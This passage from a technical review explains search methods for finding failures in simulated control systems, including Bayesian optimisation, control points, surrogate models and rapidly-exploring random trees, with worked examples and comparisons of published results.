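The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts both a cost and an uncertainty for any sequence that the simulator has not run. A function $k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}')$, the *kernel*, expresses how similar the costs of two sequences should be, typically more similar the closer the sequences are. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the costs of the runs so far, measured from their average. The predicted mean and variance at a new sequence $\mathbf{x}$ are then

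$$\mu(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(\mathbf{x}) = k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K + s^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between past runs, the vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains those between $\mathbf{x}$ and each past run, and $s^2$ is the variance of any noise in the cost. When $\mathbf{x}$ is near a past run, the prediction is close to that run's cost and the uncertainty is small, but as $\mathbf{x}$ moves away from all past runs, the prediction returns to the average and the uncertainty grows. The noise term accounts for randomness in the simulator, which is one reason Corso and colleagues call the method a natural choice for safety validation.

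An *acquisition function* uses the two predictions to choose which sequence to simulate next. The *lower confidence bound* picks the sequence with the smallest $\mu - \kappa\sigma$. Suppose the surrogate predicts a cost of 5 with a standard deviation of 1 for sequence A, and 8 with a standard deviation of 4 for sequence B. At $\kappa = 0.5$ their bounds are 4.5 and 6, so the search runs A, which has the lower predicted cost. At $\kappa = 2$ the bounds are 3 and 0, so it runs B, whose cost is more uncertain.

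Another rule, the *probability of improvement*, picks the sequence with the best chance of a cost below a target $\tau$:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \mu(\mathbf{x})}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}\right).$$

The target is normally the lowest cost found so far. If that is 6, A has an 84% chance of beating it and B has a 31% chance. But a tester wants a failure, and a slightly nearer miss is worth little. If the target is instead the failure threshold of 0, B has a 2% chance of beating it and A has less than one in a million. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022) replaced the lowest cost with a fixed target, testing both 0 and −1. They also tested *Thompson sampling*, which draws one random cost function from the surrogate and picks its lowest point.

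After the simulator has run the chosen sequence, the algorithm adds the new cost to the data, refits the surrogate and chooses again. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. The method also suits only moderate numbers of inputs, and Ramezani and colleagues put the limit for one common version at about ten. With more inputs than that, standard Bayesian optimisation spends too many runs at the edges of the search space, where every input is near its upper or lower limit. *BEACON* (2024) combines Bayesian optimisation with CMA-ES.

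### The length of the run

The exponential growth of the search space with the number of time steps is, for Corso and colleagues, the biggest drawback of optimisation.

However, the size of the space alone doesn't make a search hard. In the drift example with five possible values per gust, a simple search starts with every gust at zero and tries all five values for the first gust while leaving the others unchanged. It keeps the best value, 2, and moves on to the next gust. Eight gusts of 2 bring the vehicle to 16, so the search finds a counterexample within 40 runs, although there are 153 billion possible sequences. With 160 gusts and a threshold of 160, it would need 400 runs. The number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the sequence because each gust affects the final position independently of the others.

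This independence doesn't hold for real controllers. A gust may be harmless by itself but dangerous just after the controller has corrected for an earlier one, so the search has to find the right combination of gusts, and longer runs contain more combinations. If the score also stays flat until the combination is nearly complete, an optimiser does little better than trying sequences at random. The techniques below all add an assumption about where failures lie, and each can miss failures that don't fit its assumption.

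#### Control points

The most common method is to describe the whole input with a few numbers. In the drift example, four *control points* can set the wind, each for four steps. With five possible values for each, there are $5^4 = 625$ sequences instead of $5^{16}$, few enough to try them all. Failures are also more common in this smaller set. The vehicle ends at four times the sum of the control points, so a run fails when they add up to 4 or more. This happens in 70 of the 625 sequences, or about one in nine, compared with one in 380 in the full set. The smaller set still includes the most likely failure, a steady wind of strength 1, so this search can find it.

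The price is that no wind can change within a four-step block. A wind that alternates between 2 and 0 also ends at 16, but the search can't produce it. This does no harm in the drift example, where only the sum of the gusts matters. Now imagine a vehicle that sways, and fails when

$$x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 + \dots - x_{16} \ge 16.$$

By symmetry, this vehicle has the same failure probability as the original, and 401 million of its 153 billion sequences fail. But four equal gusts in a row contribute $x - x + x - x = 0$, so the total is zero for all 625 sequences built from such blocks, and all of them pass.

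A real benchmark behaved much like this. In it, a neural network controls a steam condenser and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second run. None of the methods in an early comparison found a counterexample. The known one is a periodic input that switches between its highest and lowest values. Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* that a generator of regular pulses finds it with any of the optimisers in the comparison when only the period is free. They also measured how much of the frequency range random inputs from each kind of generator cover. After 1,000 signals, inputs made from control points had covered no more than 10%, while sine waves had covered the most.

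This choice made a large difference in their tests on 44 requirements. With one free parameter per input, the pulse generator led to counterexamples for 33 of them, whichever optimiser they used. With five parameters and a Bayesian optimiser, it led to a counterexample for every requirement in at least one of five attempts. But extra parameters can also make a search less successful. One optimiser falsified the steam condenser requirement in one of five attempts with three parameters and in none with five. By contrast, on a gearbox requirement that fails only after a particular sequence of gears, one search method's success rate rose from 80% to 100% with more control points.

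Choosing the right description of the input is thus part of solving the search problem. Where teams may choose their own input format, the ARCH-COMP rules therefore require them to justify it without using knowledge of the solutions.

#### Local models and random embeddings

Control points reduce the number of inputs before the search begins. Bayesian optimisation can also handle more inputs by modelling part of the space at a time. *Stochastic optimisation with adaptive restarts* (SOAR), which Corso and colleagues describe, uses two layers of Gaussian processes. A global process covers the whole space and helps to choose promising regions. Within a region, a local process guides a finer search until the objective value stops improving, then the algorithm moves to another region.

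TuRBO, the method that Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues adapted, fits its surrogate inside a box around the best sequence so far, called the *trust region*, instead of fitting a global model. The algorithm doubles the sides of the box after several improvements in a row and halves them after several failures to improve. When the box becomes too small, the algorithm starts again with a new one. The local model works better than a global one when the cost function has large flat areas or sudden jumps, because the box can shrink until the surrogate fits.

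With *random embeddings*, the algorithm picks a random matrix $A$ and searches over a short vector $\mathbf{z}$, using $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{z}$ as the full sequence. This can work if only a few directions in the space of sequences affect the cost. In the drift example there is one such direction, the sum of the gusts, and nearly any random line through the space leads to a failure if the search follows it far enough. But if gusts can't exceed 2 in either direction, the algorithm has to cut every gust far along the line back to 2 or −2. The run then fails only if at least twelve of the sixteen gusts point the same way, which happens for about one random line in thirteen. Ramezani and colleagues criticise embeddings because values pile up at the limits in this way, and because nobody knows in advance how long $\mathbf{z}$ should be.

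They compared TuRBO with standard Bayesian optimisation and with a version that starts from a prior about where failures lie. The prior $\pi(\mathbf{x})$ favoured inputs near their limits, since many known counterexamples lie there. At simulation $j$ the algorithm multiplies the acquisition function by $\pi(\mathbf{x})^{b/j}$, where $b$ expresses confidence in the prior, so the influence of a wrong prior fades as evidence accumulates. Two other methods used no surrogate. One searched along random lines, and the other alternated between random inputs and *corners*, where every input is at one of its limits. Each attempt used at most 1,000 simulations. The table gives the share of successful attempts, with the average number of simulations in those attempts in brackets. TuRBO used the lower confidence bound.

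| Requirement | Inputs | Standard Bayesian | TuRBO | Bayesian with prior | Line search | Corners and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox (AT9) | 40 | 0% | 100% (225) | 0% | 100% (75) | 0% |
| Chain of cars (CC4) | 40 | 0% | 95% (717) | 0% | 10% (620) | 0% |
| Chain of cars (CC4) | 8 | 0% | 80% (348) | 30% (629) | 40% (381) | 0% |
| Chain of cars (CC2) | 40 | 100% (6) | 90% (104) | 100% (30) | 90% (304) | 100% (1) |
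| Modified gearbox (AT′8) | 10 | 100% (47) | 30% (679) | 100% (83) | 55% (324) | 100% (5) |

In the chain of five cars, the search controls only the first, and the requirements in the table concern the gap between the last two. On the hard problems in the first three rows, the method never succeeded without the trust region but usually did with it. On CC4 with 40 inputs, the acquisition function mattered as much as the trust region. When it was probability of improvement with a target of 0, the search never found a failure, instead of finding one in 95% of runs.

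The ranking is reversed in the last two rows. Trying corners solved both problems almost at once. Standard Bayesian optimisation also did well, probably because it tends to search the edges, where these failures happened to be. TuRBO, which corrects that tendency, did worse. A sensible tester would therefore try the corners first, which takes only a few simulations, and use the surrogate for requirements that no corner violates.

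The two rows for CC4 also show that an optimiser can succeed with a long input. TuRBO succeeded more often with 40 inputs than with 8, though it took twice as many simulations. The two versions also differ in how they join the control points, so the number of inputs may not be the only cause of these differences.

#### Descriptions instead of sequences

A search can also leave sequences behind and look for a rule that describes failing ones. Corso and Kochenderfer proposed this in 2020, on the hypothesis that a short formula in temporal logic can often describe the disturbances that cause a failure. A *failure description* is a formula $\varphi$ such that every sequence that satisfies it leads to failure:

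$$\mathbf{x} \in \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; c(\mathbf{x}) < \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the failure threshold. *Genetic programming* searches for such formulas. It stores each one as a tree, with operators such as "always" and "and" at the branches and statements about single disturbances at the tips. Crossover swaps branches between trees, and mutation changes an operator or a number. To score a formula, the algorithm generates sequences that satisfy it, simulates them and takes their average cost. Generating them is a hard problem in general, and Corso and Kochenderfer solved it only under certain assumptions.

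In the drift example, "every gust is at least 1" is a valid description. It is equally short for 16 gusts or 16,000, so a longer run enlarges the space of sequences but not the space of simple descriptions. It also shows an engineer more clearly than a list of 16 numbers that a persistent side wind is the problem.

Every run that fits the description fails, but most failing runs don't fit it. Under the disturbance model, all sixteen gusts reach 1 with a probability of about $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$. The description explains why the vehicle fails, but it is almost no help in estimating how often, because it covers only about one in 200 million of the failures that would occur.

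### Searching a cheap model first

Some industrial simulations take hours per run, so even a few hundred runs are too many. ARIsTEO, another ARCH-COMP entrant, does most of its searching on a fast approximate model instead. In the competition, it ran the real simulator once and fitted the model to the inputs and outputs. A standard falsification tool then searched the model for a failure, and ARIsTEO checked each failure it found on the real simulator. If the real simulator also showed the failure, the search ended. Otherwise, ARIsTEO added the new run to its data, refitted the model and searched again.

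ARIsTEO's surrogate model predicts the output signals step by step, so the falsification tool can use it as a simulator. A Gaussian process instead predicts the score of a whole run. The competition version of ARIsTEO's model computed each new output as a weighted sum of the last two outputs and two earlier inputs. A model this simple can miss behaviour such as a sudden gear change, which leaves the search without useful guidance. ARIsTEO's competition results are consistent with this limitation. With free input formats, it succeeded in all ten attempts on five gearbox requirements and in none on the other five.

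FlexiFal uses a *decision tree*, which predicts the robustness of a run through a series of yes-or-no questions about its inputs. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf with a predicted value. The algorithm finds a leaf with negative robustness, or the one closest to zero if none is negative, and reads off the conditions that lead there, such as "throttle above 60 in the first segment and brake below 10 in the third". It then simulates random inputs that meet those conditions. If none of them fails, it adds more runs to the data and builds a new tree. An engineer can use the conditions, like a failure description, to see where failures are likely, but an input that meets them isn't guaranteed to fail.

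The *IRTest* method goes further by using a surrogate trained on another system. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on the failures of one software agent and use it to test a different one. The network estimates a run's chance of failure from its starting conditions, so the search chooses these rather than whole disturbance sequences. With probability $\varepsilon$, it draws the next starting state from the natural distribution. Otherwise it keeps drawing until the network predicts a chance of failure above a threshold. It retrains the network on the results after every 5,000 tests. Yang and colleagues call this a Bayesian optimisation strategy, but it doesn't use a Gaussian process or estimate the network's uncertainty.

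They tried it on three small simulated environments: a chase, a navigation task for three agents, and a two-legged walker. They measured *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the network ranks failures above passes. Over 150,000 tests with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, average precision rose from 0.08 to 0.16 in the chase, from 0.12 to 0.59 in the navigation task, and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker.

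The network didn't always catch more of the failures when its ranking improved. In the chase, the share of its alarms that were real failures rose from 6% to 25%, but the share of all failures that it flagged fell from 56% to 24%, because it got better at finding one part of the failures and missed much of the rest. The random draws are meant to prevent such gaps, and with unlimited testing they reach every failure state. That guarantee is weak for a realistic number of tests. If the network overlooked a kind of failure as rare as the one in the drift example, the random fifth of the tests would find it once in about 158,000 tests on average, which is more tests than the whole experiment ran.

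For smaller budgets, IRTest mixes three ready-made networks and learns only how much weight to give each. After 10,000 tests in the navigation task, the mixture had an average precision of 0.54, against 0.21 for the retrained single network. But Yang and colleagues had trained one of the three networks on the agent under test, and that network scored 0.67 by itself. The experiment shows that the method can identify the right surrogate when it is among the candidates, but a tester with a new system would not normally have a surrogate already trained on it.

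Surrogates reduce the computation needed for each step of the search, and control points and descriptions make the search space smaller, but all these methods choose all of a run's disturbances before the simulator starts. If a 60-second run comes close to failure only at the end, the optimiser has to simulate the first 59 seconds again to try a different last second.

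## Path planning through the simulator's states

A search that has saved the simulator's state at second 59 can load it and simulate only the last second, so it can try a hundred different endings in less simulated time than two full runs. Saved states also describe the search space more compactly than disturbance sequences do. In the drift example, the state is the time and the position, whether the run has 16 gusts or 16,000. A plot of the states reached so far shows which regions the search has missed.

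Path planning exploits both advantages by searching for a route from the initial state to any failure state, using disturbances to steer the system. Most planning algorithms don't suit this problem. Classical planners need a description of the system in a formal language. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can work with a black box, but it scales badly to large or continuous state spaces. Robotics researchers faced the same obstacles when planning robot movements, and some of their planners need only a simulator. One of these is the *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT), which LaValle introduced in 1998. Corso and colleagues find that it has seen extensive use in safety validation.

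### Growing a tree of states

Each node of the tree is a state that the simulator has reached, and each branch is the disturbance that led there from the node before. The tree starts with the initial state as its only node, and the algorithm then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a random target state $s_{\text{goal}}$.
2. Find the node $s_{\text{near}}$ that is closest to the target.
3. Choose a disturbance $x_{\text{new}}$ that moves the system from $s_{\text{near}}$ towards the target. With a black box, this usually means trying several disturbances and keeping the one that ends closest.
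4. Simulate one step, $s_{\text{new}} = f(s_{\text{near}}, x_{\text{new}})$.
5. Add $s_{\text{new}}$ to the tree as a child of $s_{\text{near}}$.
6. Stop if $s_{\text{new}}$ is a failure, if the budget has run out, or if the tree covers enough of the state space.

When the tree reaches a failure, the disturbances along the path from the root form the counterexample.

Suppose the tree for the drift example has three nodes, written as (time, position): (0, 0), (1, 1.2) and (2, 0.5). The algorithm draws the target (5, 8). The straight-line distances from the nodes to the target are 9.43, 7.89 and 8.08, so it extends the tree from (1, 1.2), the nearest node. It tries gusts of −0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, which lead to positions 0.8, 2.1 and 2.8 at time 2. The last is closest to the target, so the algorithm adds (2, 2.8) to the tree. The target only sets the direction in which the tree grows, so the vehicle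 doesn't need to reach it.

The choice of node depends on how the distance weights time against position. If one time step counted twice as much, (2, 0.5) would be the nearest node and the tree would grow from there instead. Robustness scores have the same problem of scale, and the tester has to choose the weighting before the search begins.

Random targets make the tree spread out. Each node has a *Voronoi cell*, the region of points closer to it than to any other node. Nodes at the edge of the tree have the largest cells because no nodes lie beyond them, so the algorithm extends them most often. This tendency is called the *Voronoi bias*. According to *Adaptive Sample Bias for Rapidly-exploring Random Trees with Applications to Test Generation* (Kim and Esposito, 2005), RRT is also *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a counterexample exists, the chance of finding one approaches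 1 as the number of nodes grows. This result doesn't give the number of nodes a particular search needs.

Basic RRT needs few simulations on an easy problem. Suppose every target in the drift example is the distant point (16, 30), and each expansion tries ten gusts from the disturbance model. The largest of ten such gusts averages 1.54, so sixteen expansions take the vehicle to about 25, past the threshold of 16. This takes 160 one-step simulations, or as much simulated time as ten full runs. Plain Monte Carlo needs 31,600 runs on average to find a failure. However, the failure RRT finds typically has a probability density about a million times lower than that of the steady wind, because nothing in basic RRT favours likely failures.

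Basic RRT doesn't need a robustness score, so it avoids the faults of those scores. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) lists this as one of the method's advantages for falsification. The paper grows its tree in the space of output values and times, because a black box may not reveal its full state, but notes that exploring this space is not enough in general. A requirement can depend on the order of events. Suppose the drift vehicle fails only if its position is above 5 at time 4 and below −5 at time 12. A tree may cover both regions with the (time, position) nodes (4, 6) and (12, −6) on different branches, yet contain no failing run.

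### Adapting the tree to testing

A robot's motors can usually take it where the planner wants, but disturbances have much less control over a system designed to resist them. Kim, Esposito and Kumar (2005), in *An RRT-Based Algorithm for Testing and Validating Multi-Robot Controllers*, identify this as the main difference between testing and robot planning. The *reachable set*, every state that some disturbance sequence can bring about, is typically a small part of the state space.

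If gusts in the drift example cannot exceed 2 in either direction, the vehicle is somewhere between $-2t$ and $2t$ at time $t$. When the algorithm draws targets evenly from positions between −32 and 32, half of them are out of reach. If the tester doesn't know the limits and uses −100 to 100 instead, 84% are out of reach. For unreachable targets, the algorithm keeps selecting the same nodes on the boundary of the reachable set, where the tree cannot grow any further. Most of the modifications to RRT are meant to avoid this waste.

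#### Where to put the targets

*Guided RRT*, or g-RRT, was developed by Nahhal and Dang to draw more targets where the tree is sparse. It divides the state space into regions $B_1, \dots, B_n$, gives each a weight $w(B_i)$, picks a region with probability

$$P(B_i) = \frac{w(B_i)}{\sum_j w(B_j)},$$

and draws the target evenly from inside it. The original version bases the weight on how much a new node in the region would improve a measure of coverage. A later version uses the region's discrepancy, which Corso and colleagues define as its share of the nodes minus its share of the volume. The weight has to fall as this number rises, but the survey prints a function that rises with it. Taken literally, its formula would send more targets to crowded regions. The method also has a weakness that no change of sign can cure: a region may be empty because nothing can reach it, and the low coverage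 there attracts targets all the same. In related work, Dang and Nahhal, in *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems For Circuit Validation*, used a faster variant of RRT on analogue and mixed-signal circuits and studied when it preserves good coverage.

Kim and Esposito aim for failure instead of coverage. They draw targets from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the failure region and adapt its spread to how well the tree is growing. An expansion is successful if the new node is closer to the target than the old one was:

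$$d(s_{\text{new}}, s_{\text{goal}}) < d(s_{\text{near}}, s_{\text{goal}}).$$

The survey prints this inequality the wrong way round. If $\beta$ is the share of successful expansions among recent ones with targets inside the failure region, the standard deviation of the targets becomes

$$\sigma = (1-\beta)(\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min}) + \sigma_{\min}.$$

When every expansion succeeds, $\sigma$ drops to its minimum and the search moves directly towards failure. If none succeeds, $\sigma$ rises to its maximum and the targets spread out, so that the search can try other routes.

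They tested this on a simulated hovercraft with six state variables. The craft starts in strong wind and has to reach a "bad" region in calm air. In the wind, the tree often failed to grow towards the region, and the targets spread out. Once the tree reached calm air, the targets moved closer together again. The table gives averages over ten trials, all of which found a counterexample.

| Distribution of targets | Nodes, hovercraft | Time, hovercraft | Nodes, thermostat |
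|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3,556 | 1,754 s | 356 |
| Fixed, moderately concentrated | 1,017 | 490 s | 164 |
| Fixed, strongly concentrated | 912 | 408 s | 112 |
| Adaptive | 678 | 343 s | 88 |

Most of the improvement came from aiming at the failure region, and adapting the spread cut the number of nodes by at most another quarter. The thermostat problem is to find out whether a heater can be on for more than two-thirds of the time. Its failure states are hard to hit because runs enter them only by a narrow margin, but concentrated targets helped there too. Neither problem has traps where heading straight for failure doesn't reach it, so the experiment doesn't show how much adaptation would help in problems that do, where it matters most.

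#### Which node to extend

Straight-line distance takes no account of where the system can go. In the drift example, a target at (1, 3) lies only 1.02 from the node (2, 2.8), but no gust can take the vehicle back to time 1. Kim and colleagues therefore use a distance that depends on the system's dynamics. In Corso and colleagues' account it is an estimate of the *time to go*:

$$t(s_{\text{near}}, s_{\text{goal}}) = \frac{d(s_{\text{near}}, s_{\text{goal}})}{v},$$

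where $v$ is the fastest rate at which any disturbance can reduce the distance from $s_{\text{near}}$. If no disturbance can reduce it, the time is infinite. With gusts limited to 2, this rules out (2, 2.8) for the target (1, 3), because every step adds more distance in time than a gust can remove in position. Calculating $v$ exactly requires the equations of the system, but a tester can estimate it from short simulations, at the cost of extra runs for each candidate node.

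A simpler remedy is to penalise nodes for failed expansions. If $n_f$ expansions of a node have produced nothing new, the algorithm adds $\lambda n_f$ to the node's distance from every target, where the tester chooses the constant $\lambda > 0$. The algorithm therefore gradually stops selecting a node stuck on the boundary of the reachable set. Kim and Esposito's version excludes a node after one failed expansion. This saves more simulations, but it may discard a node that could have grown towards a different target.

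Neither rule depends on how dangerous a node is. *RRT\**, by Karaman and Frazzoli, adds a cost. In the version Corso and colleagues describe, it extends the lowest-cost node within a certain radius of the target. Dreossi and colleagues used the robustness of the unfinished run as the cost.

*Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tuncali and Fainekos, 2019) adapts RRT\* to traffic. Each target is a short stretch of path for the other vehicles, with a speed and a direction. The algorithm selects the five nodes whose vehicles are closest behind the start of those paths, runs a short simulation from each, and keeps the result with the lowest cost.

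The simulator version of RRT\* had to leave out *rewiring*, which attaches an existing node to a new one when the new node offers a better way to reach it. Rewiring is easy on a map, where a waypoint stays in the same place however the robot gets there. In a simulation, reaching a node by a different route would leave the vehicles in slightly different positions, so every later state on that branch would be wrong and the simulator would have to rerun the whole branch.

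Their cost function is also unusual, because it doesn't reward the worst crash. If another car swerves into its lane at the last moment, even a perfect controller will crash, and engineers learn little from that. Tuncali and Fainekos look for collisions that the car could almost have avoided and for near misses, using

$$c = (1 + a)\,(v^2 + \tau^2),$$

where $v$ is the relative speed at impact, $a$ is the fraction of the car's side that the impact covers, and $\tau$ is the shortest time to collision during the run. For a crash, $\tau$ is zero. For a near miss, they calculate $v$ and $a$ as if the vehicles had carried straight on. In metres and seconds, a bump at 2 m/s over a quarter of the side costs 5, and a crash at 10 m/s over half of it costs 150. A near miss with the same geometry as the bump and one second to spare costs 6.25. The search thus prefers the bump and the near miss to the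 serious crash.

#### Which nodes to keep

A tree can still fill up with useless or nearly identical nodes, so Tuncali and Fainekos add two tests for new nodes. The *transition test* compares a new node's cost with its parent's and applies the acceptance rule of simulated annealing, except that the temperature can also rise. The temperature falls whenever the algorithm accepts a worse node, and rises after many rejections in a row to help the tree escape a local minimum. The *novelty test* compares the relative positions and speeds of the vehicles with those already seen, and rejects nodes that are too similar.

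The two researchers had earlier tested cars with an optimiser and a few control points, which limited the shapes of the paths. The tree does not restrict the shapes in this way, and the search can stop an unpromising run early while others continue.

Some parameters that the search can choose, such as a vehicle's mass, stay fixed throughout a run. Two states with different masses can't belong to the same tree, because no disturbance leads from one to the other. Esposito and colleagues therefore grow a forest, with one tree for each value. They stop extending a tree when it has covered enough of the state space or no longer grows, and start another with a new value. Each additional fixed parameter multiplies the number of trees needed.

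### Growing backwards from a crash

When failures are rare, a tree that starts from normal driving may never come near one. In *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues (2019) started the tree from a failure instead. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The search controls the front car's acceleration and looks for ways to cause a rear-end collision. Each node holds the positions and speeds of both cars.

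They first improved the forward search by giving it a target that is easier to reach. They call a state *unsafe* if an emergency stop by the car in front would cause a collision even if the ACC car braked as hard as possible. Far more runs pass through an unsafe state than end in a crash. As soon as the search tree reaches an unsafe state, the algorithm makes the front car brake fully, and the crash follows.

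The backward search begins with unsafe states and looks for a safe state that leads to one of them. A black-box controller cannot run backwards, so the algorithm guesses an earlier state. It picks a random acceleration for the ACC car, calculates where the car would have been a tenth of a second earlier, and uses RRT to find a matching earlier state for the front car. It then runs the real controller forwards from this guess and keeps the new node only if the cars enter an unsafe state again. The search ends when the tree contains a safe state. The original algorithm uses the forward simulation only to decide whether to keep the new node, although Corso and colleagues describe the simulation as replacing the old states on the branch.

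Koschi and colleagues ran four methods 100 times each on three controllers, with a limit of 600 time steps. The table shows how many runs found a collision, with the average computing time in brackets.

| Controller | Standard forward RRT | Forward RRT with unsafe states | Backward RRT | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional-integral | 0 (85 s) | 94 (11 s) | 100 (0.3 s) | 1 (18 s) |
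| Intelligent Driver Model | 0 (83 s) | 13 (74 s) | 100 (0.5 s) | 11 (16 s) |
| With collision avoidance | 0 (85 s) | 0 (82 s) | 100 (0.3 s) | 0 (9 s) |

Standard RRT did worse than random inputs. On the first controller it entered unsafe states 4,306 times, but it went on exploring instead of making the front car brake. Exploration alone evidently works poorly when a crash requires a sustained, specific action. Even the improved forward search had no real advantage over random inputs on the second controller. It found 13 collisions and random inputs found 11, but random inputs found nearly four times as many per second of computing.

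The backward search looks far better than the rest in these figures, which don't fit the survey's remark that it is computationally more expensive. But it needed only about one time step per run, so its counterexamples began about a tenth of a second before the crash became unavoidable, in a situation that the search had chosen. The results don't show whether the controller would ever get into that situation.

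For the controller with collision avoidance, Koschi and colleagues also required a more convincing starting state, with a gap of at least 235 metres between the cars. The search then took 16 minutes instead of a third of a second. In the resulting scenario, the ACC car is travelling at 43 m/s, although its set speed is 30 m/s, and approaches a car travelling at 19 m/s. The ACC car could have avoided the collision by braking earlier, so the controller does have a flaw, but the scenario doesn't show how the car came to be going so fast.

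A fourth controller came with a formal proof that it could not cause a collision. The proof covered the design, but the backward search ran the program and still found a collision, which exposed an error in how the controller's code was generated. After a correction, the search found no more collisions.

These controllers are short formulas in a simple model of two cars on a straight road. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) lists the study among model-based approaches and cautions that such results do not necessarily apply to the driving software in a real car.

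### Joining separate pieces of runs

RRT has to build an unbroken branch from the start to a failure. *Multiple shooting* instead begins with many short, separate simulations, called segments, looks for a chain of them that almost joins up, and then tries to close the gaps. Most versions do this using the system's equations or gradients, which aren't available in a black-box search.

Zutshi and colleagues found a way around this in 2014. They divide the state space into cells and treat two segments as connected if one ends in the cell where the other starts. The method works as follows:

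1. Take the cells that contain the initial states, draw several states from each, and simulate one step from each state with a random disturbance.
2. Record which cell each segment reaches, and continue from the new cells. This keeps the search close to the reachable set.
3. Look for chains of cells that lead from an initial state to a failure.
4. Replay the disturbances of each chain as one continuous run. If a run fails, return it.
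5. Otherwise, make the cells smaller and repeat, keeping only segments that lead into cells on the promising chains.

In the drift example, suppose the cells are 1 unit wide. One segment goes from 0 to 1.4, and another starts at 1.9, in the same cell, and goes to 3.8. The chain seems to reach 3.8, but the two gusts of 1.4 and 1.9 take the vehicle only to 3.3. A chain of sixteen segments can have fifteen such gaps. If they all point the same way, a chain that seems to end at 16.5 may actually end as low as 1.5. With cells an eighth as wide, the total error is below 2. The vehicle doesn't react to its position, so the gaps only add up. In an unstable system, an early gap can grow with every step, so the cells have to be much smaller.

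Large cells can produce false leads, and small ones can make the search miss real failures because too few segments meet in the same cell. The search stops if it finds no chain, but it may simply have drawn too few segments. The search also needs a simulator that can start from any state in a cell, including states that no run has visited. Backward RRT has the same requirement. For a controller with internal memory, a position and a speed are not enough to define such a state.

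### Trying long, extreme inputs first

*Las Vegas tree search* also builds runs piece by piece, but its tree contains sequences of disturbances instead of states. The underlying method, introduced by Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues (2018) in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, starts with a coarse division of the inputs in both time and value, and refines it as needed. The search is based on the assumptions that extreme disturbances are more likely to cause a failure than moderate ones, and that few failures require disturbances that change rapidly.

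Each piece consists of one disturbance held for $\ell$ time steps. Longer pieces have more extreme values. Before the search has tried anything, the weight of each length is $2^{-(\ell_{\max} - \ell)}$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest. With $\ell_{\max} = 4$, the algorithm picks a four-step piece 53% of the time and a one-step piece 7% of the time. As it rules out long pieces, their weight falls and it turns to shorter ones. (The survey says at one point that the weights favour small $\ell$, but its formula does the opposite.)

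Once the length is set, the algorithm chooses between four options with equal probability: a piece it hasn't tried at this point in the run, a random piece it has tried, the tried piece with the lowest cost, and the tried piece that leads to the lowest cost one piece later. After each new piece, it decides whether to return the run, extend it or start again from the beginning, based on the interval of scores the run can still achieve. With an "always" requirement, it can rarely abandon a run early.

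On the drift example with gusts limited to 2, holding each extreme gust for four steps leaves 16 possible runs, 5 of which fail. On the swaying vehicle, where four-step control points did not work, Las Vegas tree search can move on to shorter pieces. But it tries fine detail late, so a failure that depends on a moderate disturbance at one precise moment is among the last it will find.

Searching the tree of disturbances requires less of the simulator. The search has to score unfinished runs but doesn't have to read or restore the simulator's full state. Monte Carlo tree search, a method from reinforcement learning, uses a similar tree.

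### Long runs and unreliable replays

Longer runs also need longer branches. In the drift example, the state space is still two-dimensional with 16,000 gusts, but every branch that reaches the end has 16,000 nodes. Corso and colleagues warn that long runs may require prohibitively large trees. Holding each disturbance for several steps shortens the branches, but has the same drawback as control points. Koschi and colleagues save memory by deleting nodes without children, but the search can then no longer branch from those nodes.

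The search also gets harder as the number of state variables grows. With ten values for each of the hovercraft's six variables, the state space has a million cells, and a traffic scene with a dozen vehicles has far more variables. The adaptive search needed only 678 nodes for the hovercraft because it could grow toward a known failure region. If the system has no failure, or the tester doesn't know where failures lie, the tree has to spread through the whole reachable set.

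The savings depend on restoring saved states. Tuncali and Fainekos store the state of the vehicles and the controllers at each node, along with recent inputs and states if the sensors have delays. If the simulator can't restore all of this, the search has to replay each branch from the root. Extending a node at step 15 of the drift example then takes 16 steps instead of one. The search can still choose where to branch, but it loses most of the savings in computing time.

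Replay doesn't reliably reproduce a stored state if the simulator draws random numbers that the search doesn't control. If each step of the drift example adds hidden noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a replay of fifteen steps typically ends about half a unit from the position stored in the tree. With a controller that is sensitive to small differences, the same noise can produce a completely different run. Fixing the random numbers makes the tree valid again, but the search then covers only one noise sequence, and a failure it finds may depend on that sequence.

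## Reinforcement learning of an adversary

Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a rule that picks the next disturbance from the current situation. If hidden noise moves the vehicle off its expected course, the policy still works from the vehicle's new position. A search tree consists of stored runs, so it helps only while the simulator can reproduce them. Corso and colleagues list this tolerance of random simulators as a strength of reinforcement learning. They also expect policies to suit long runs, because a policy doesn't have to specify the whole disturbance sequence. Many of the learning algorithms need only a simulator that can reset and step forward.

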